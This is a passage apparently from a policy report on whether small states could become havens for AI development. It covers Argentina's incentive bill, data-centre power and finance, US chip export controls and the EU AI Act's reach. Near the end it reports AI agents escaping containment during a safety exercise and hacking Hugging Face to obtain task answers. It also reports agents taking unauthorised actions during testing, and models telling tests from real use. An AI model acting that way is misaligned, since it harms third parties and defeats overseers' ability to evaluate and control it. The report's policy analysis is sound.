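Foreign investors have good reason to worry about Argentina's recurring economic crises, so Milei is also offering them money and guarantees. His government already runs an incentive scheme for large investments, known by its Spanish initials, RIGI. A bill nicknamed the "Súper RIGI" would cut corporate income tax from 25 to 15 per cent for projects of at least $1 billion in AI and other new industries. A data centre with a taxable profit of $200 million a year would then pay $30 million instead of $50 million. Because 15 per cent is also the global minimum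 tax, other countries would have no top-up tax to collect unless other incentives reduced the bill further. Punto Biz's *El Gobierno da otro paso con el Súper Rigi* (2026) adds that projects would get customs, currency and regulatory benefits for 30 years.

Argentina has about 46 million people, and a country of that size would normally lose too much domestic revenue by cutting taxes to attract foreigners. The bill limits the loss through a form of ring-fencing, admitting only industries that the government considers "genuinely new" to Argentina, which currently pay little or no tax there. Opposition politicians complain that the text doesn't specify which companies it is for.

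The lower house passed the bill on 24 June 2026 by 130 votes to 106, with seven abstentions (Cámara de Diputados, *Diputados le dio media sanción al “Súper RIGI”*, 2026). One supporter argued that capital has no homeland and goes where it finds business and secure institutions. An opponent said the bill violated at least ten articles of the constitution.

The bill then stalled in the Senate, where the government had hoped for a vote on 10 September. At the beginning of the month, four senators from parties allied with the government refused to sign the committee report because they wanted more protection for Argentine industry, according to Perfil's *Aliados del Gobierno trabaron el dictamen del Súper RIGI* (2026). The government conceded a minimum share for local suppliers and a requirement that large data centres have their own electrical substations, but M24Digital's *Super-RIGI* (2026)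 reports that it still lacked the signatures it needed. The concessions also add further delay, because an amended bill has to return to the lower house (Ybarra, *Patricia Bullrich encuentra obstáculos en el Senado*, 2026).

Perfil's *Milei convocó a sesiones extraordinarias en el Congreso* (2026) reports that Milei put the bill on the agenda again when he called Congress into extraordinary session for December. The bill was still not law at the start of December. On 29 October, the Senate approved a different incentive scheme by 60 votes to 2. That scheme offers faster tax refunds for investments of at least $12 million, according to Perfil's *Milei sumó a extraordinarias dos proyectos de aliados clave* (2026). It too needs the lower house's approval.

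### What Argentina has attracted

Visitor logs obtained by the Associated Press show that Milei or his aides met representatives of OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Oracle and several data centre companies, as well as the investor Peter Thiel. Crusoe, which helped build OpenAI's largest campus in Texas, asked Argentine energy officials for talks about investments with US government backing.

The largest announced project is Stargate Argentina, named after OpenAI's data centre programme. On 10 October 2025 OpenAI and an Argentine company, Sur Energy, announced a letter of intent for a data centre in Patagonia of up to 500 megawatts, costing up to $25 billion. OpenAI would be the main buyer of its computing capacity. Sur Energy would build and run the centre with a cloud company that neither company has named. A year later, AgendAR's *La IA y la Argentina* (2026) found no known investment decision and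 no construction. The full $25 billion would be about 3 per cent of the $777 billion that analysts expected five American technology companies to invest in 2026.

Other plans are no further along. Green Capital, a Polish renewable energy company, wants to build a $3 billion data centre in Patagonia and lease it to technology firms, but had no customer by November 2026. Pampa Energía, one of Argentina's largest power companies, has offered gas-fired electricity for a site near Vaca Muerta and is looking for a developer. *OpenAI targets Argentina's freezing Patagonia* (Cawley, 2026) gives a range of 120 to 3,000 megawatts for the wind-powered projects of Green Capital and another developer, FlexDomes. InfoMoney's *Frio e terras baratas* (2026) describes Argentina's data centre projects as early-stage.

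The Senate's delay can't explain all of this, because Stargate Argentina was supposed to use the existing RIGI scheme. According to AgendAR, the countries that win data centres offer reliable power, grid connections, quick permits and long contracts with an identifiable partner. ABC News reports that Argentina is also behind in the competition to become a regional data centre hub, while its neighbours are trying to attract American technology companies with cheap land, renewable power and growing fibre-optic links.

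Lax AI rules seem to have mattered little to the interested companies. Green Capital's head of international development attributed its choice to competition for grid access in crowded parts of America and Europe. If OpenAI rented computers in Patagonia, it would still be a Delaware company with customers all over the world, so Argentina could exempt it from few of the rules on its models. Laxer rules for the data center itself would be a more immediate benefit, since Milei's incentives don't require companies to disclose how much energy and water they use or to reserve any computing capacity for Argentines.

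A host also needs investors to trust it for much longer than a ship register does, because a data centre in Patagonia can't be moved to another country as easily as a ship can change registers. Argentina holds its next presidential election in October 2027, and Milei's successor could drop his promise not to regulate AI. The bill's 30-year guarantees are meant to protect investors from tax changes, but investors would have to trust later governments to honour them.

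### Smaller states and Austria

Human Progress recommends four smaller countries to AI start-ups as "flags of convenience": Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador. Their main attractions are low taxes and easy incorporation. Estonia doesn't tax profits that a company reinvests, the Emirates charge between zero and 9 per cent, and El Salvador exempts technology companies from tax on income and capital gains. Singapore also offers research grants and has good universities. Estonia is an odd choice for escaping AI regulation because it belongs to the EU, where the AI Act applies.

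None of the four has drawn a frontier developer away from the United States. The Cayman Islands are the legal seat of three AI developers, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, but those companies went there to raise foreign capital long before they built today's AI models.

According to Toma, Austria reportedly urged the EU in 2026 to explore attracting Anthropic, and presented predictable law as a reason for the company to come. In June, US restrictions had blocked access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model for several weeks, disrupting businesses and governments in Europe. The Trump administration had also reportedly threatened Anthropic's government contracts after the company refused to let the military use its models for certain purposes.

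Anthropic would have faced stricter written rules in the EU than in most of the United States, so Austria was not proposing an AI haven in the usual sense. It hoped that a developer might accept more regulation in return for less political interference, but Anthropic has not moved. The idea has a precedent in the Cayman Islands, where good courts and stable government helped to attract funds, though Cayman also offered those funds freedom from tax.

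Toma doubts that such a move would give a developer much independence. He estimates that the United States controls about three-quarters of the world's computing power for frontier AI, and that American companies supply around 70 per cent of Europe's cloud market. Anthropic could move its offices, staff and legal seat to Vienna and still depend on American chips and data centres. Washington could regain its influence over the company by cutting off either.

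## Whether a small state could host the chips, power and capital

Liberia runs the world's largest ship register with little more than a statute and an American management company. But a country that wanted to host the training of a leading AI model would need a data centre like Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, owns it, and Anthropic also uses it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such sites through satellite images, permits and company filings, knows of no larger AI data centre.

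In late November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2's computers could draw 1,246 megawatts, about one and a half times the average use of the city of San Diego. Cooling and other equipment typically add 20 to 50 per cent to that. The site's chips had the computing power of 1.475 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit. These figures are approximate, and Epoch AI reckons in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that about 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

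The site was built quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), land clearing began in February 2025 and the first 110,000 or so chips were running by October. By June 2026 the site had reached 946 megawatts at an estimated cost of $35.8 billion, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, puts the cost per gigawatt at nearly $40 billion, and The Information reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put it as high as $50 billion.

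A host would also have to keep building. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin that would reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

### Electricity in four havens

Four of the places that register ships, companies or gambling sites have less generating capacity between them than the computers in Memphis can draw.

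| Place | Generating capacity (megawatts) | Share of the 1,246 megawatts at Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malta | 806 | 65% |
| Grand Cayman | 166 | 13% |
| Liberia | 146 | 12% |
| Marshall Islands | 30 | 2% |
| All four | 1,148 | 92% |

The figure for Malta overstates the power it can reliably generate, because 268 megawatts of it is the peak output of solar panels. Those panels generated 351.5 gigawatt-hours in 2025, an average of only 40 megawatts (NSO Malta, 2026). The other 538 megawatts are conventional plant, according to Enemalta's *Delimara Power Station*. Malta can also import 200 megawatts by cable from Italy.

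Liberia's total capacity consists of an 88-megawatt hydroelectric plant, a new 20-megawatt solar plant and a 38-megawatt oil-fired plant. The Executive Mansion's *President Boakai Welcomes Restoration of Damaged Mount Coffee Turbine* (2026) describes the first two, and Open Infrastructure Map shows the third. The country already runs short of electricity in the dry season. According to a World Bank blog post, it should have 187 megawatts of capacity by 2030, when demand could be 388 megawatts. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Marshall Islands Energy Snapshot* uses data from about 2019, and a new power station in the islands' capital is due for completion in late 2026.

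A developer can get around the limits of an existing grid by bringing its own generators. xAI did this in Memphis by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there. If so, it found more convenient rules without leaving the Memphis area. An island would have to ship in the fuel as well as the turbines.

A small haven could host a much smaller site. The Caribbean Utilities Company's *2026 First Quarter Report* (2026) gives Grand Cayman's record peak demand as 129.5 megawatts, which leaves 36.5 megawatts of spare capacity. If the utility kept no reserve for breakdowns and cooling used its usual share of the power, that would run about 30,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 per cent of Colossus 2's total.

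Money is at least as scarce. By June, Colossus 2 had cost about 40 times the Liberian government's annual revenue, so foreign investors would have to pay for such a site.

### A model of trade in compute

In *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper, Lokshin (2026) asks whether countries with cheap electricity could attract that money and export compute. He treats an hour of computing as a good that countries make and trade, and follows it from the data centre to the buyer.

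The model starts with the cost of production in each of 85 countries, which depends on hardware, electricity and the data centre itself. Lokshin corrects electricity prices for subsidies, since a government that sells power below cost is paying for part of the export. Hot countries also spend more on cooling.

In the model, training can be sold worldwide because the buyer needs only the finished file of weights. Inference costs more to deliver to distant users because they notice delays. Economists call this an iceberg cost because they treat it as if part of the cargo melted on the way.

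Finally, buyers add a "sovereignty premium" to the price of compute from countries they distrust. A producer wins an order only if it is still the cheapest after these additions, and it can't sell more than its capacity.

Production costs differ by only 12 to 20 per cent between countries, because hardware makes up roughly 90 per cent of the total and chips cost much the same everywhere. Costs differ far more in shipping, where an American crew can cost more than five times as much as a foreign one.

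Suppose an hour on one chip costs $2.00 to produce in Germany, of which $1.80 is hardware. A country that halves the other 20 cents of costs can offer the same hour for $1.90. If a German bank adds 10 per cent because it doubts that country's courts or politics, it will treat the price as $2.09 and buy at home. When Lokshin includes such premiums, nearly all of developing countries' potential exports to the rich countries of the OECD disappear.

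Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model, but it has 5 megawatts of data centres and almost no foreign investment in them. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most data centre investment among developing countries, although all three rank in the middle on cost.

The size of the distrust premium is debatable because, unlike the price of electricity, it can't be observed directly. Some of the other inputs also rest partly on judgment. The grid reliability index in *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), for example, combines governance scores with grades that Lokshin assigned himself. But the model's main conclusion is consistent with where the money has gone, and it resembles Dharmapala and Hines's finding that low taxes were associated with more American investment only in well-governed countries.

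A promise not to regulate AI could raise the premium for a small state, because Lokshin's list of what exporters need includes enforceable data governance and stable regulation. A haven with trusted courts might avoid most of the premium but still face high power prices, which are common on small islands. The Marshall Islands charged businesses about 41 US cents per kilowatt-hour, so a chip that needs 2 kilowatts would use about 81 cents of electricity an hour.

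### How much lax rules would have to save

Investors usually demand a higher return from an operator in a developing country than from Amazon or Microsoft. Lokshin calculates the effect of a gap of 10 percentage points in the cost of capital, the average return that a project's lenders and shareholders require. It adds about $0.29 to the cost of an hour on one chip. For 100,000 chips running all year, the penalty is

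100,000 × 8,760 hours × $0.29 ≈ $254 million.

Cheap electricity would offset only part of this penalty, which is about four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers. Even if the haven had the cheapest power in that group and its rival the most expensive, the haven would save about $64 million a year, and lax rules would have to save it the remaining $190 million.

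That sum would pay for 380 lawyers, auditors and safety engineers at $500,000 each. The rules for one data centre seem unlikely to require that many, especially since a host state can waive only its own rules.

Getting the site running sooner could be worth more than the $254 million annual penalty. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), a forum post, suggests that a developer might pay a cloud company about $12 billion a year for 1.2 gigawatts. At that rate, 100,000 chips like the first ones at Colossus 2, which would need about 0.3 gigawatts with cooling, would rent for about $3 billion a year. Each year's penalty therefore equals about a month's rent, and a haven could offset five years of it by opening about five months before its rival.

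A country with spare power and quick permits might get a data center running sooner than a place where grid connections take years. But that advantage would come from its planning and energy rules, and some American sites are hard to beat on speed. Colossus 2 had its first chips running eight months after land clearing began.

The penalty would also be smaller if a rich foreign company guaranteed the debt. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors committed $34.5 billion for chips that Anthropic will lease in the United States. Broadcom, a supplier that benefits from the deal, backs the largest part, which pays 5.75 per cent. A smaller part pays 8.5 per cent, partly because it lacks that backing and partly because its lenders are repaid last. On Lokshin's assumptions, a gap of 2.75 points would add about $70 million a year to the cost of financing 100,000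 chips. In a small foreign state, lenders would also have to consider what the next government might do.

### American control of the chips

A host with enough power and money would still need chips, and a few companies supply most of them or the machines to make them. TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* estimates that Nvidia has 88 per cent of the market for graphics chips used in AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. The United States applies its export law to advanced AI chips even when a factory in Taiwan makes them, because the factory relies on American technology.

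China has the main alternative, but it is still far behind. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and cost about $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. It has less than 6 per cent of Colossus 2's compute and cost about two and a half times as much per unit of compute.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports for the US Commerce Department, tightened its rules on AI chips on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule restored licence requirements for chips going to three groups of countries, which include China, the Gulf states and Kyrgyzstan. It also extended the requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS saw a risk that buyers would divert chips. Companies with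 American headquarters can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the seller reports the transaction.

Liberia, the Marshall Islands, the Cayman Islands and Malta are in none of these groups, so a company could generally send chips there without a licence. But an exporter to any country needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo.

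The BIS threshold is low, at 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach it. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

The condition also applies after the chips are sold. A site in the Cayman Islands that started with European customers and later took on a large Chinese one could need a licence, even if its current owner had not bought the chips from the original exporter. Sites that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing limits.

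Incorporating abroad does not exempt a company from the rule, because the test is where the company has its headquarters. Alibaba is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in Hangzhou, so it counts as Chinese under the rule.

Washington can also ask the host government for promises. In 2024 BIS created a scheme that let approved foreign data centres get chips faster. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that operators might have to give details of their customers and security, and that the host country had to assure the United States that the technology would be "safe and secure". A haven that promised its customers no supervision could hardly give that assurance.

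### The contrast with ship registries

The United States tolerated the early open registries because they were useful to its shipowners and defence planners. The US government could have pressured the registries through its ports, but they did not need it to supply anything. Once Liberia had its registry law and American managers, it could add ships without anyone else's permission.

An AI host depends on a continuing supply of American-controlled chips. A project that needs a licence cannot proceed without Washington's approval, and Washington can introduce a licence requirement where none exists. DayOne, a data centre company based in Singapore, had the equivalent of 280,000 H100s at its site in Johor, Malaysia, by January 2026. Ten months later, Washington began requiring a licence for new chips going to Malaysia.

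The November rule lets American developers expand in Malaysia or Brazil more easily than local companies can, much as the American government once let its shipowners use Panama's flag. The United States might accept an AI haven on similar terms if the haven mainly served American companies, but it has little reason to supply one that promises to keep American rules out.

American policy is also hard to predict. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the system. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China and Macau. The November rule tightened controls on access from abroad but formally removed most of the Biden system,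 including its controls on exporting model weights.

### Bargaining after the data centre is built

Before construction, a developer can make countries compete for the project. Once the developer has paid for the building, the power connection and the chips, leaving is expensive, so the host country can bargain harder. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain in 1971, when governments were demanding better terms from foreign companies that had already built mines and oil wells.

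A shipowner largely avoids the problem. Registering the bulk carrier in the earlier example costs only $5,500. If the flag state raised its annual charge by $50,000, the owner could switch to a similar register without rerouting the ship and recover the cost within weeks.

A data centre's owner could remove the chips but would have to leave the rest. Suppose a company installs $10 billion of chips and expects to use them for five years. On average, the chips lose about $167 million in value each month, even when idle. A six-month move would therefore cost the company $1 billion, plus the building it leaves behind. The host could demand almost that much extra before the company would be better off leaving. The host could also hold the chips at customs, and the company might need American permission to send them elsewhere.

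The company would also need somewhere to put the chips. Epoch AI points out that empty land is no substitute for a site with a large power connection, permits and equipment. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that power, cooling, network delay and reliability limit where compute can go. Developers have to build their data centres on some government's territory unless they put them in orbit.

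Investors anticipate this, which is one reason they charge more to lend in countries they don't trust. Sealand's takeover of HavenCo is a small example of what they fear. Argentina is offering 30-year guarantees to try to reassure them.

The company keeps some power over its host. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so the owner of a data centre soon has to decide whether to buy new ones for the same site. The owner of a mine may go decades without a similar chance to leave. A host that behaves badly could end up with an empty building, and a government that seized the chips could not easily replace them or run the developer's models without the developer's help.

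The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research group, argues that the countries that host AI data centres will shape who controls AI. That is plausible for a country that can also secure its own chips. A small host can stop a training run on its territory, but it would have trouble starting another without its foreign partners.

### Renting and linking data centres

A developer doesn't need to own a data centre or be in the same country as one. Anthropic uses computers in Memphis that belong to SpaceX, and a company in Bermuda could rent machines in Texas. The haven would then not need its own chips, power or capital, but it would have no authority over the machines, which Texan and US federal law would still govern. Remote access therefore makes it easier for a haven to be a developer's legal seat, but doesn't help it host the machines.

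Spreading one training run over several sites might let smaller places take part. Chips training the same model work on different batches of data and regularly combine their changes to the weights. This requires a lot of communication, which is easier inside one building than between cities, but companies are starting to train across sites. Neowin's *These are the biggest AI data centers owned by Big Tech* reports that Microsoft has connected its Atlanta data centre to one in Wisconsin.

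However, Microsoft's example joins very large sites. The computers at its Atlanta site can draw 636 megawatts, nearly four times Grand Cayman's entire generating capacity. Powering Colossus 2 would take the entire generating capacity of about 42 countries like the Marshall Islands. Dividing the training among several host countries would give each of them less bargaining power over the developer, but more governments could interrupt the training.

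### Falling costs

*Sovereign by necessity?* reports that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Over three years, that cuts the requirement by a factor of more than 20, not counting any improvement in chips. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could cost less than $10 million in 2026.

A small state could therefore host the training of a model that would have been impressive a few years ago. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) found that Brazil and Mexico could train smaller models on existing industrial power connections. It also concluded that export controls would not be an obstacle, because every project it considered needed far fewer than 50,000 chips. That conclusion may no longer hold for Brazil, where most buyers headquartered outside the United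 States now need a licence.

Epoch AI found that the cost of the final training run for leading models had multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. At that rate it rises more than fortyfold in three years, so a small host would fall further behind the leaders even as its own models improved. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that growth in frontier computing may be slowing, but attributes this to shortages of power, capital and data, and small states have trouble supplying at least power and capital.

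### Mid-sized states with energy

The best candidates for hosting large sites outside the United States and China are countries with plenty of energy and money. Energy Connects' *AI infrastructure is an energy decision before it is a technology decision* argues that cheap, reliable power gives the Gulf a lasting advantage. In 2025 Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company, Humain, with plans for several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years and a separate 500-megawatt project with the chipmaker AMD. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates would have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s by December 2026 and 2 million by 2028.

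Smaller countries are also trying to host AI chips. Armenia is installing 50,000 as part of a $4 billion project, according to Lokshin. GZERO Media (2026) discusses the appeal of Trinidad and Tobago, a gas producer with about 1.5 million people, and notes that a data centre for training AI can be far from its users if it has enough reliable power, land and internet connections.

According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts of AI data centres would equal half of France's generating capacity and 90 per cent of Britain's, but economies of that size could still build several gigawatt-scale sites.

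These countries show that a host doesn't have to be a great power. The Gulf states can pay for their own projects, so Lokshin's financing penalty matters less for them. They still need American licences for the chips, and their partners include OpenAI, Nvidia and AMD. They offer gas, land and state money, which developers would want even if every country had the same AI rules.

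## Whether moving abroad escapes the rules of large markets

As of December 2026, few governments have binding rules that an AI developer might want to escape. The most demanding are in the EU's AI Act of 2024. A company that supplies a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) must document how the model works, respect copyright and, if the model is especially powerful, test it for serious risks. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to the compliance site Tech Jacks Solutions, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus kept that date but postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan, until December 2027 or August 2028. The amendments also gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

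*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws on the most powerful models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, which can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

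Most other jurisdictions require much less. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no leading developer of their own. Only 22 per cent of the provisions found were legally binding, and none of the 19 others legally required developers to evaluate their models. South Korea has a comprehensive AI statute that covers foreign companies with Korean users, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Japan's 2025 law has no penalties for private companies.

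### What an exemption is worth

A haven can charge for lax rules only if its customers would otherwise face strict ones. For example, a developer in Tokyo has no reason to pay Bermuda for a freedom it already has in Japan.

The American state laws are not very expensive to obey either. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks, and Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, when hardly any law required it. On Lokshin's figures, even a haven in a developing country with very cheap electricity would have to save a developer about $190 million a year for every 100,000 chips, or 190 times California's maximum fine, to offset the higher cost of finance there.

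Federal penalties could be heavier. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill of June 2026, proposed fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A company that defied it for a year could owe $365 million. Even fines this large would create demand for havens only if companies could avoid them by moving.

### The reach of the EU AI Act

Article 2 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, defines whom the Act covers. Clause (a) covers providers that put an AI system into service in the EU or place a system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It applies whether the provider charges for the model or gives it away (White & Case, 2024). Clause (b) covers deployers in the EU, which are organisations that use an AI system in their work. Clause (c) covers providers and deployers in other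 countries if people use the system's output in the EU. Clause (d) covers importers and distributors.

Article 2(1)(c) of the EU AI Act is meant to stop a European company from avoiding the law by sending its data abroad, having a foreign contractor run the AI and taking back the answers. The clause's limits are less certain. It requires only that the output be used in the Union, while the Act's preamble refers to output that the provider intends for use there. The clause plainly covers a contractor working for a French client, but a foreign provider that had no idea its output would end up in France has a better defence.

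The law firm Bird & Bird notes that foreign providers must also appoint an authorised representative in the Union. For a general-purpose model, the representative keeps the technical documents and answers the AI Office's questions. If the provider breaks the rules, the representative must resign and tell the office. Free open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

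The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For practices that the Act prohibits, such as exploiting people's disabilities to manipulate them, the maximum is 7 per cent or €35 million.

### A haven developer with French customers

Suppose a developer registers on a Caribbean island with no AI law and trains its model in a data centre there. It earns €10 billion a year worldwide, of which €1 billion comes from the EU, mostly from French software companies that pay to use the model over the internet.

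Selling those subscriptions places the model on the EU market, so clause (a) applies. The developer must appoint a representative, perhaps a law firm in Paris, before the first sale. If training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A developer in San Francisco with the same customers has the same duties.

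If the island company ignores the EU's rules, the Commission can fine it up to €300 million, which is 30 per cent of its European revenue. The island's courts probably wouldn't collect a foreign government's fine. But the Commission can also order the company to withdraw the model from the EU market, and French customers and distributors have offices and bank accounts that European authorities can reach. If the company makes 40 cents of profit on each euro of European sales, losing the market would cost it €400 million a year, so it should comply unless compliance costs more than that.

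The EU doesn't need the island's agreement for any of this, because it acts against something in its own territory. For the same reason, Dutch inspectors can detain a Liberian-flagged tanker without Liberia's agreement, and a government can collect a top-up tax without the tax haven's.

The island company might try to avoid the Act by selling its model only to a recruitment firm in Switzerland, which uses it to rank job applicants for a French employer. Clause (c) covers the Swiss firm because the employer uses the rankings in France, although the rules for hiring systems don't apply until December 2027. The island company has a better chance of avoiding the Act, because clause (c) concerns complete AI systems and the company supplies only a model. It could also forbid its customers to use the model in the EU. If one of them then builds a product on it for the European market, the Commission's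 guidelines treat that customer as the model's provider, so the provider's duties fall on a company that wants European customers.

A developer might also comply with the EU's AI Act only for its European customers. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument that AI compliance is easy to divide this way, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the full documentation only for Europe. By contrast, companies had to rebuild their systems to obey Europe's data protection law, and then had little reason to keep a laxer version for other countries. The opposing argument is that the EU's code of practice, a voluntary route to compliance with the Act, requires safety measures in the model itself. Making a separate model for each market would be expensive, so companies that sign the code would apply it worldwide. For a developer that needs the European market, the second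 argument seems right about safety training and the first about paperwork. A haven could therefore offer such a developer little of value beyond relief from paperwork for customers outside Europe.

The case for complying depends on how much a developer earns in each market. Some large companies publish this in their annual reports.

| Company and year | Revenue | Share from the United States | Share from Europe |
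|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2024 | $350 billion | 49% | 29%, including the Middle East and Africa |
| Meta, 2024 | $165 billion | 38%, including Canada | 23% |
| Amazon, 2024 | $638 billion | 69% | 12% from Germany and Britain alone |
| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | $282 billion | 51% | Included in 49% for all other countries |

These figures include advertising, shopping and office software, so they are a poor guide to income from AI models. They still matter for fines, because the Act bases maximum fines on a company's entire revenue. Alphabet's maximum fine for breaking the general-purpose model rules would be $10.5 billion, based on its 2024 revenue. Developers that mainly sell AI may also depend on foreign customers. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of its Claude models came from outside the United States, though that figure measures use, not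 payment.

### Where the reach stops

The AI Act barely applies to a model that only its developer uses. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as Springlex's *Article 2 Scope* shows. The island company could train a very powerful model and use it only to trade shares or to design its next model. Clause (c) might apply if the company sent the model's reports to a French client, but it would hardly cover the trading profits.

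California goes further than the EU on internal use. Under SB 53, large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally and send summaries of the results to the state. The law's definition of a developer doesn't depend on where the company is registered, but California would struggle to enforce this duty against a company with no staff, sales or assets there. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the US Senate to require independent checks on models and called for more examination of them before companies deploy them "both internally and externally".

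Secrecy makes the EU's rules harder to enforce. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, but only the company and perhaps its cloud supplier know how many operations a training run has used. Satellite images can reveal the largest data centres, but not what their chips are doing.

Even when a model enters the market, a regulator may learn less from testing it than a port inspector learns from boarding a ship. A faulty lifeboat is still faulty during an inspection, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may go undetected. Records of how the developer trained the model could help, but those are in the haven.

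Some harms don't require a sale. In July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their task, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Schwab and colleagues cite 19 cases in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing them. If something similar happened in the island's data centre, the company could harm Europeans even if it had no European customers. The victims could sue and prosecutors could bring charges, but only after the harm and perhaps only with the island's help.

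The rules also have to be enforced in the markets they cover, and the AI Office has had its full powers for only four months. Schwab and colleagues discuss the policy analyst Anton Leicht's view that enforcing the Act against leading developers is politically fragile, and that Europe can no longer regulate foreign technology companies without much resistance. The top-up tax supports his concern, since American pressure won an exemption for American companies. Such pressure would help developers backed by Washington, wherever they were registered, but would do little for one that had moved to an island to avoid American rules.

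Finally, a company can withhold a product. Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment there was unpredictable. Apple held back AI features from European iPhones the same year and released them the following spring. A company that stays out of Europe altogether has no duties under the Act but earns no European revenue, so this works best for a developer whose customers are elsewhere or that doesn't need customers.

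### The bills before Congress

Under a market-access rule for AI, a company can build what it likes but must meet conditions to sell it. Some American politicians now want to limit development itself, but none of their bills had become law by early December 2026.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act is the least strict and sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version would have required audits and incident reports, with duties that varied by the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

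A licence for release works much like the EU's rules. An island company that wanted American customers would need approval, so it would gain no advantage by moving abroad. The licence would have little effect on a company that didn't sell to Americans.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the developers used them internally or released them. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of its research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The bill would also include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to the sponsors' outline (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*,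 2026). Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, so a company that wanted to move abroad would have plenty of time to prepare.

American officials can't enter a data centre on a foreign island without permission. Congress could get around this by barring developers from selling in the United States unless they admitted evaluators to all their sites. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010, which covers foreign banks' American customers, worked in a similar way. This condition still wouldn't work on a developer that could do without American customers.

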